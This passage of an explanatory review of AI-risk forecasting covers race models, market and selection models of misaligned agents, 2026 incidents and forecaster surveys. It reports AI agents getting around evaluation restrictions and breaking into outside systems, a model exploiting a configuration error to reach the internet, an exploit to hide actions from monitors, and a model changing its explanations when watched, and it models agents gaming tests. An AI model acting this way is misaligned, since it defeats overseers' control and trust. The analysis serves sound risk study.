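The case without information shows how the trade works. All the teams choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* improves its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to a successful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the improvement is worth *s* × *e* × *ε*/*µ*. The price is an extra chance *ε* of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting precautions when the two are equal:

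*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that is above 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own choice. The formula depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, so halving the enmity between ten teams helps as much as removing five of them.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a few settings.

| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill (*µ*) | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If they know only their own capability | If they know everyone's |
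|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Whatever the teams know, risk rises with the enmity between them and falls as skill is given more weight. Risk is always lowest when the teams don't know anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, so a team with a narrow lead takes few precautions.

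Extra teams usually raise the risk too, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and having more teams makes a weak winner less likely. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues think technology largely determines how much skill matters relative to risk-taking, although funders could favour research approaches in which taking risks gains little. They think enmity between teams is easier to influence, through shared discoveries, merged projects or agreements on common aims. Teams that trust each other could also agree to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium.

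The percentages deserve little weight because the model assumes that teams reach equilibrium immediately and that every precaution slows them down. It leaves out developers' incentive to be careful when an accident would drive customers away.

### Can market prices restrain misaligned systems?

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models one such restraint. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, published the paper in November 2026. It shifts attention from the developers' choices to those of the AI systems. Firms hand computing capacity *A* to an AI agent, which can do useful work or divert an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing a software test without delivering the software. The agent chooses *b* to maximise:

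*m* × profit from the remaining capacity + *ψ* × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀)

The second term is a proxy score, an apparent achievement that the owner doesn't value. Its weight, *ψ*, measures how misaligned the agent's objective is, and *b*₀ sets how quickly further diversion stops being rewarding. The parameter *m*, the share of income people expect to keep, allows for a possible economy-wide loss.

If many agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI to combine with workers, so they hire less and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which draws agents back towards real work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

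A second force works against it. Total diversion *X* raises the probability of a common loss, 1 − e^(−*ξX*), where *ξ* measures how sensitive the hazard is to diversion. A loss cuts firms' income to a fraction *ρ* of its original level but leaves the agents' proxy scores unchanged. As a loss becomes more likely, agents gain less from real work relative to cheating, so they divert still more. This feedback would vanish if a loss reduced proxy scores by the same proportion as firms' income.

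The strength of the feedback can change the kind of outcome the economy reaches. In one illustration, where a loss destroys 99% of output and *ξ* is 5, agents could settle at diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity with the same inputs. The probability of a common loss is about 14% at the lowest level and 99% at the highest. The outcome depends on what agents expect others to do, though the middle one is unstable.

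In this illustration, agents divert nothing if the proxy weight is below about 0.0167, and only the high-diversion outcome is possible above about 0.0272. According to the model's equations, if the weight rose past the upper limit, an economy in the good state would go from diverting about 15% of its capacity to about 90%. A sensitivity test that varied the weight in small steps could miss this jump if it stopped just short of the limit.

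To find plausible magnitudes, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, about 10,000 imaginary software firms over one year. In their central estimates, agents would divert 1% to 6.5% of capacity if there were no common risk, and the chance of a common loss would be 0.5% to 2.5% if agents diverted a tenth of capacity. People would keep 80% to 90% of their income after a loss. Each of the twelve sets of answers gives a single equilibrium. Across the sets, equilibrium diversion ranges from 1.0% to 6.6% and the probability of a loss from 0.1% to 1.3%.

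Common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion in these cases. When agents divert little, the feedback depends largely on *ξ*(1 − *ρ*), the rate at which expected income falls as diversion rises. That product is 4.95 in the three-outcome illustration but over a hundred times smaller in the twelve sets of answers, between 0.008 and 0.036, so the feedback is much weaker. The low level of diversion itself comes mostly from the language models' initial assumptions, as Pinter acknowledges.

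These answers are AI systems' judgements about AI systems, and Pinter couldn't verify the exact model versions. The questions also held the agents' capability and the firms' controls fixed, so they leave out the pressures of a race. More adverse inputs gave worse results. Two of the 36 scenarios the language models proposed have loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%, even though each has only one equilibrium. Pinter also combined values from one response's ranges in a way no language model had proposed, and that combination allows three equilibria. A common loss in this survey means the destruction of at least 5% of output, so even these figures are very different from probabilities of permanent disempowerment.

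The same reactions make correction harder. If all firms pay for tests that make cheating less rewarding, useful production expands and wages rise. Real work then becomes less profitable, and agents undo part of the improvement. In the model, a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification works better, reducing both diversion and the risk of a common loss.

Concentration also has a less clear effect here than in most versions of the race. A single provider controlling many firms' agents would weigh the danger that diversion poses to all its clients, which favours real work, against the fact that diversion holds down their wage bills, which favours cheating.

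### Will people stay able to correct AI systems?

Bates found that containment best separated low-risk from high-risk worlds, but each of his respondents gave containment one fixed number. In Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), people's influence over AI depends on how both people and AI systems behave. Their model applies natural selection to lineages of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure. Some copies in a lineage do work that benefits people, which reduces their own replication by an amount *c*, and the rest only replicate.

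In each generation there is a probability *p* of a failure that hits the whole lineage. People then restore some of the copies, and favour the helpful ones with accuracy *s*. Helpfulness works as insurance for the lineage, because it slows growth in normal times but improves survival after a failure. If restoration is the only reward people offer, selection favours this share of helpful copies:

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *h*) ÷ (2*s* − 1), limited to between 0 and 1

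Here *h* is AI systems' ability to restore themselves relative to people's ability to restore them. With a 5% chance of failure, a 10% cost, perfect accuracy and no self-restoration (*h* = 0), half the copies are helpful. The share drops to 38% at 90% accuracy, and to 26% if *h* is also raised to 0.1.

The human population survives only if the share of helpful copies exceeds a threshold. This threshold rises with the harm self-directed copies do relative to the good helpful ones do. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs per scenario to see how often selection favours a large enough share. With their baseline input ranges, it did so in 2.4% of draws.

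They then moved the ranges to more favourable values. The table gives the percentage of draws that passed when they changed one range and when they changed the other three.

| Range | Only this range made favourable | The other three made favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are frequent | 11.9% | 71.9% |
| People identify and restore helpful copies accurately | 10.4% | 62.9% |
| Being helpful costs little | 20.1% | 66.4% |
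| Survival needs only a small helpful share | 5.5% | 88.9% |

When all four ranges are favourable, 99.7% of draws pass. Lo and Zhao conclude that the difficulty comes from the combination of assumptions rather than from any single one.

The ranking of the inputs also depends on whether conditions are assumed to be mostly bad or mostly good. From the pessimistic baseline, lowering the cost of helpfulness produces the largest increase in the share that pass. From the favourable case, the share falls most, from 99.7% to 62.9%, when people's ability to tell which systems are helping them returns to its baseline level. The survival threshold matters least in both cases.

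The sampling method affects the results less than the ranges do. Drawing failure rates and costs evenly across their ranges, instead of on a logarithmic scale, lowers the baseline share of draws that pass from 2.4% to 1.5%. Two other sampling changes raise it to 3.2%. Changing the incentives has a larger effect. If people also reward helpful systems between failures, with extra resources worth 20% of normal growth, 36.4% of draws pass. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so the percentages describe the model's behavior across assumed values and are not forecasts.

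Self-restoration makes sustained helpfulness slightly rarer. Selection favours no helpful copies at all in 92% of baseline draws when AI systems can't restore themselves, and in 95% when they have a tenth of people's restoring capacity. Self-restoration has a larger effect on what happens to people afterwards. While AI depends entirely on people for restoration, a shrinking human population also weakens AI growth, which limits the harm. That limit disappears once AI systems can grow without people.

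People's ability to control AI systems can also decay. Checking which systems are helpful takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so selection favours people who leave the checking to others. In an extension of the model, control also requires people who can still work without AI. The share who keep that ability equals the probability of a serious AI failure divided by the cost of staying independent, capped at 100%. Below that cap, halving the probability of failure halves people's power to penalise misbehaving systems. A long period without accidents would then leave people less able to correct a large one.

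Good behaviour under supervision can also mislead forecasters. In simulations that removed controls after 40 AI generations, helpful activity still averaged at least 87% of the total over the next 50 generations, but its long-run share in the same cases was between 20% and 48%. These results depend mostly on an analogy with biological reproduction, but companies choose which models to copy and can retrain them. Even so, a forecaster who estimates correctability from years when people still control which systems run could be measuring something temporary.

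### How much risk is worth taking?

An economic model's results can depend heavily on an input, such as risk aversion, that doesn't directly affect the probability of catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid it. A planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk, and may prefer not to develop transformative AI unless the risk can be eliminated.

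That result holds unless we assume that the benefit people get from extra consumption has no upper limit. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a future without transformative AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. If even limitless wealth could be worth no more than 1.5, the planner should accept at most a one-in-three chance of extinction to get it. If it could be worth 100, the planner should accept a chance of up to 99%, even though the actual probability of extinction is the same.

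Risk aversion therefore drives the decision, and it affects a Carlsmith-style estimate only through what people then do. A cautious planner who delays development lowers the probability that anyone builds dangerous systems. But developers in a race each decide for themselves, and a cautious one may lose to a bolder rival. Growiec and Prettner's planner would still pay a great deal for safety even when benefits have no limit, which suggests the case for spending on safety is firmer than the case for stopping.

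### Pressure and restraint in 2026

Developers were visibly competing as they released models in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), published in July, covered new systems from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. In November, Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cited a Mozilla estimate that leading American models were only about four months ahead of competitors whose weights anyone can download. In the race model, a developer with so short a lead has less reason to take precautions.

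Companies also held back some of their own AI work. OpenAI pulled a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to a commentary on the conservative site RedState (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*). It had also paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October, The Straits Times reported (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anthropic delayed the initial training of a recent model to strengthen its security, according to Business Today (*'Stop training new models'*).

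Governments also changed the timing of releases. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities, and released it publicly on 9 July.

These decisions are evidence against treating deployment pressure as irresistible. They are weaker evidence that a company would hold back for long while a rival pulled ahead, and the later premises depend on whether it would. Gan's model also suggests that the value of a pause depends heavily on when it happens. In November, Axios reported that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees feared their leaders would put profit before safety, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Investors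 can add to that cost. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the day of the Axios report, though the timing alone doesn't show that the report caused the fall.

Some developers want a shared limit, which would ease the conflict between caution and speed. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of the perplexity of the company's models, which is a measure of how well they predict text, and proposed it as one reference point for industry safety standards. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the industry could agree on common limits. In the race model, such openness about capability raises the risk if the teams keep racing. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can undermine the trust an agreement needs, so the effect of disclosure depends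 on whether an agreement follows.

The year's incidents also show a gap in Carlsmith's fourth premise, which covers systems that developers have released. In July, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to government bodies in Australia and Canada. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for all catastrophes outside his premises, including those caused by a dangerous system escaping from a laboratory. If developers respond to risk by keeping their strongest models in-house, more of the danger will fall outside his premises. Anthropic's spokesperson similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

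The record on correctability is mixed. OpenAI told reporters that it had contained the September incident, and during the pause it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments so that it could fix the flaws they found. But after reviewing model activity since July, it informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times doesn't report how long those incidents went unnoticed, which would matter most for estimating correctability.

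Two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also reported weaknesses, including an exploit in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

A model can also behave better while becoming harder to oversee. In one OpenAI test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra produced misaligned outcomes 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that in tests of its ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise when it was being watched and altered its explanations. A forecaster might lower the probability of the alignment-difficulty premise because of the test scores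 and raise that of the disempowerment premise because of the monitoring results. In Lo and Zhao's model, strong penalties combined with imperfect checks can favour systems that only appear to comply, which is a reason to treat the two premises as linked. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitoring currently works best on those tasks.

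## Which future evidence would move forecasters' estimates most?

The rankings so far come from changing a model's inputs or structure and seeing how far the total moves. Researchers can also ask forecasters directly what would change their minds. They pick an event that might happen in the next few years, then ask how likely it is and what the forecaster's estimate of catastrophe would be if it happened. They can then calculate the estimate if it doesn't happen, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the current one.

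An event's value of information is the amount the forecaster expects to learn from finding out whether it happens. It depends on both the size of the shift and the probability of the event. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and considers two invented events:

| | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average move | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
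| Event A | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points | 14% |
| Event B | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point | 2.4% |

Event B would be a much bigger shock, but the forecaster expects to learn nearly six times as much from Event A.

The last column uses a logarithmic score. If the current risk is *p* and the risk after the news is *q*, the move scores

*q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The value of information is the average score over the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Its share of the maximum is this value divided by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

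The Forecasting Research Institute used this kind of measure in two studies published in 2024. It chose a log scale because many participants gave tiny probabilities, and a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than one from 15% to 18%.

### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, argued online and held moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent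 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than Carlsmith's because it excludes a permanent loss of control that most people survived.

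The group proposed about 250 events that might change people's minds. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of the resulting questions and about an hour each on four. Almost all of the questions resolve by 2030. The table gives median answers for some of them. In the second column, the concerned group's figure comes before the sceptics'.

| Event by 2030 | Chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
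|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimate has halved | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
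| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

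Each figure is a separate median, so a row's numbers needn't average out exactly as one person's would.

Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would also update somewhat if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic would not update if alignment researchers changed their minds. Neither group was necessarily planning to copy its peers, since a participant could reasonably think that people who reason well would change their minds only if they had seen good evidence. But these questions don't identify that evidence, so they are little help in deciding which premise to study.

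Faster economic growth, the politicisation of AI and compulsory testing before release had no value for the median person in either group.

### How much of the gap could one question close?

The METR question did the most to bring the two sides together. Counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions as one, it was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a typical pair, whose estimates of 0.2% and 22.9% are 22.7 percentage points apart. If METR finds the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, the gap widens to about 30 points, because the concerned person becomes more worried and the sceptic barely moves. If it doesn't, the gap narrows to about 19. The study puts the expected gap at about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 21.7, and the small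 difference comes from the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement.

Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from nothing happening and concerned people relaxing a little.

The answer to a single question could, in principle, close most of a large gap between forecasters. The full study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two imaginary people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They differ only about how likely that growth is, so learning the answer would remove almost all their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that such a question is unlikely to exist, since people would already disagree less if it did, but that doesn't quite follow, because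 these two would disagree until they learned the answer. The study found no question like this, however. Its participants mostly disagreed about what the events would mean, as well as whether they would happen.

The concerned group found the question of whether world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070 more informative than any question that resolves by 2030. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others reasoned that AI systems must be under control in an economy growing that fast.

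Carlsmith's rule about consistent beliefs also limits how far sceptics can expect their estimates to rise. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%.

### Questions from interviews with experts

The institute's other study tested a way to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between 2022 and 2023. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would shift that estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely. That probability could be conditional on an earlier event in the same tree, so the events formed branching sequences.

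The researchers turned these into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. These were the top five:

| Question | Resolves by | Mean share of maximum value |
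|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.3% |
| AI systems take away many people's access to money, voting, movement, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 2030 | 1.7% |
| Developers must try to disable an AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.4% |

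The best of the popular questions, on whether OpenAI's "superalignment" effort would succeed, scored 0.28%.

With eight forecasters, one person's unusual answers can change a mean score substantially. These means aren't comparable with the median scores in the other study, where the concerned group's top question for 2030 scored 2.4% and the sceptics' top question 1.2%. Because superforecasters did the scoring, the ranking mostly reflects what would move people who start with a low estimate. The experts, whose average estimate was 17%, put more weight on alignment, including whether anyone will have built an aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070.

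### Do these questions point to the same premises?

The questions that would move forecasters most largely concern the assumptions that drive their estimates, although they don't map neatly onto Carlsmith's six steps. The concerned group's questions are mostly about alignment difficulty. A theoretical solution that experts accept would cut their median estimate from 25% to 2%, a twelvefold fall. In Carlsmith's model, only a change that nearly eliminated a premise could do that. The sceptics' questions are about whether AI could and would do enormous harm, which corresponds to Carlsmith's steps on high-impact power-seeking and disempowerment. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions also disagreed mostly about those later steps.

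The two groups hardly differ on timelines as Carlsmith words the premise. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 among sceptics and 2045 among the concerned. Their disagreement about timing is therefore over how long people will stay in charge after AI becomes very capable. In Carlsmith's model, that would mostly affect the probability of disempowerment.

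The groups also disagreed less about the longer term. Counting large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction, the sceptics put the risk from AI over the next thousand years at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

A premise can strongly affect a model's estimate even when forecasters expect to learn little about it soon, and correctability is an example. Bates's simulation ranked containment as the most influential factor, and Carlsmith's maximum multipliers are equal for disempowerment and alignment difficulty. Yet few of the 2030 questions test whether people could stop a system that was already doing great damage, because that evidence would usually arrive only with a disaster. Two escalating incidents in which AI killed large numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.3%, but the sceptics gave them only a 0.25% chance, so the question's value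 of information is close to zero. The conditional trees covered a longer period, and their top-ranked question combines mass deaths with a failed response.

The forum post *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests combining the two methods by having forecasters put their own probabilities into someone else's breakdown of the problem, as Carlsmith's reviewers did. That would show whether two people disagree about the probabilities or about which events matter.

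### What has happened since?

Most of the collaboration's questions don't resolve until 2030, but the AI incidents of 2026 bear on some of the important ones. Rosenberg and colleagues count autonomous hacking and attempts to get around developers' controls as power-seeking, so the July break-in by OpenAI's models seems to meet the power-seeking part of the question about disabling a costly system. It is less clear whether containing the agents, pausing training and later withdrawing a model amount to trying to "disable or destroy" a system.

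If they do, an event that the median sceptic thought 5% likely has happened years before the deadline. The two groups' answers imply that the median estimate should then be about 0.20% for the sceptics and about 30% for the concerned group, so the gap would be wider than in 2023.

The METR question is harder to satisfy because it requires a conclusion that leading models can devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. One break-in, however serious, doesn't establish all three abilities. The top two questions from the conditional trees describe much greater harm than any of these incidents caused.

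We don't yet know whether forecasters will change their estimates as they predicted. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the same people's new estimates with their earlier conditional ones. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this as questions resolve from 2030. The institute put the extinction question and four of its best indicators on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, in the *Conditional Trees* series (2024).

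Early signs from the collaboration suggest that forecasters don't predict well what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that particular policies would hardly change theirs. Yet during the project, three of the six who lowered their estimates gave the growing political response to AI as the reason, and one went from 60% to 30% partly because of it. Answers also changed when participants spent more time on a question. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if escalating warning shots happened was 37% after ten minutes' thought and 17% after about an hour, so the warning shots first raised their estimate of the risk and later lowered it.

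A conditional estimate also isn't a claim about cause. Someone might think strict AI laws would make people safer and still become more worried if governments passed them, because their passage would suggest that something frightening had happened.

### What do language models say?

Another recent study, Kauk's (2026) *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings.

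At their default settings, the models gave a mean of 10.2%, and 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of their answers between 0% and 70%. The models picked loss of control over AI as the most likely main cause in 88% of default answers. They picked a competitive race between developers in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and malicious use in almost none.

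The agreement is weak evidence that loss of control is the main driver, because the models learned from much of the same human writing, possibly including the survey's published results. About 18% of their explanations referred to experts, polls, forecasters or similar sources. Companies also train models to give acceptable answers on sensitive subjects, possibly in similar ways.

Shared errors quickly reduce the value of a large sample. If, for illustration, the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, 241 estimates would be about as informative as two independent ones. At 0.1, they would be about as informative as ten. Asking each model five times makes its answer more stable but doesn't correct mistakes that all the models share. Pinter's market model, which took its inputs from four language models, has the same weakness.

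The four causes can also overlap. In Carlsmith's argument, competition leads developers to release systems they can't control, so a race and a loss of control are steps in the same catastrophe. A model that gave loss of control as the "primary cause" might therefore still cut its estimate most if told that developers had agreed to slow down. Kauk didn't ask for conditional estimates, so the study can't test this.

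More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. This pattern is harder to explain as models simply repeating published estimates. Newer models agreed with one another more closely but didn't give higher figures, and longer reasoning barely changed the estimate. Kauk treats price as only a rough proxy for capability. He suggests testing whether models' estimates follow their measured capabilities, and whether the estimates persist when developers keep published estimates out of the training data.
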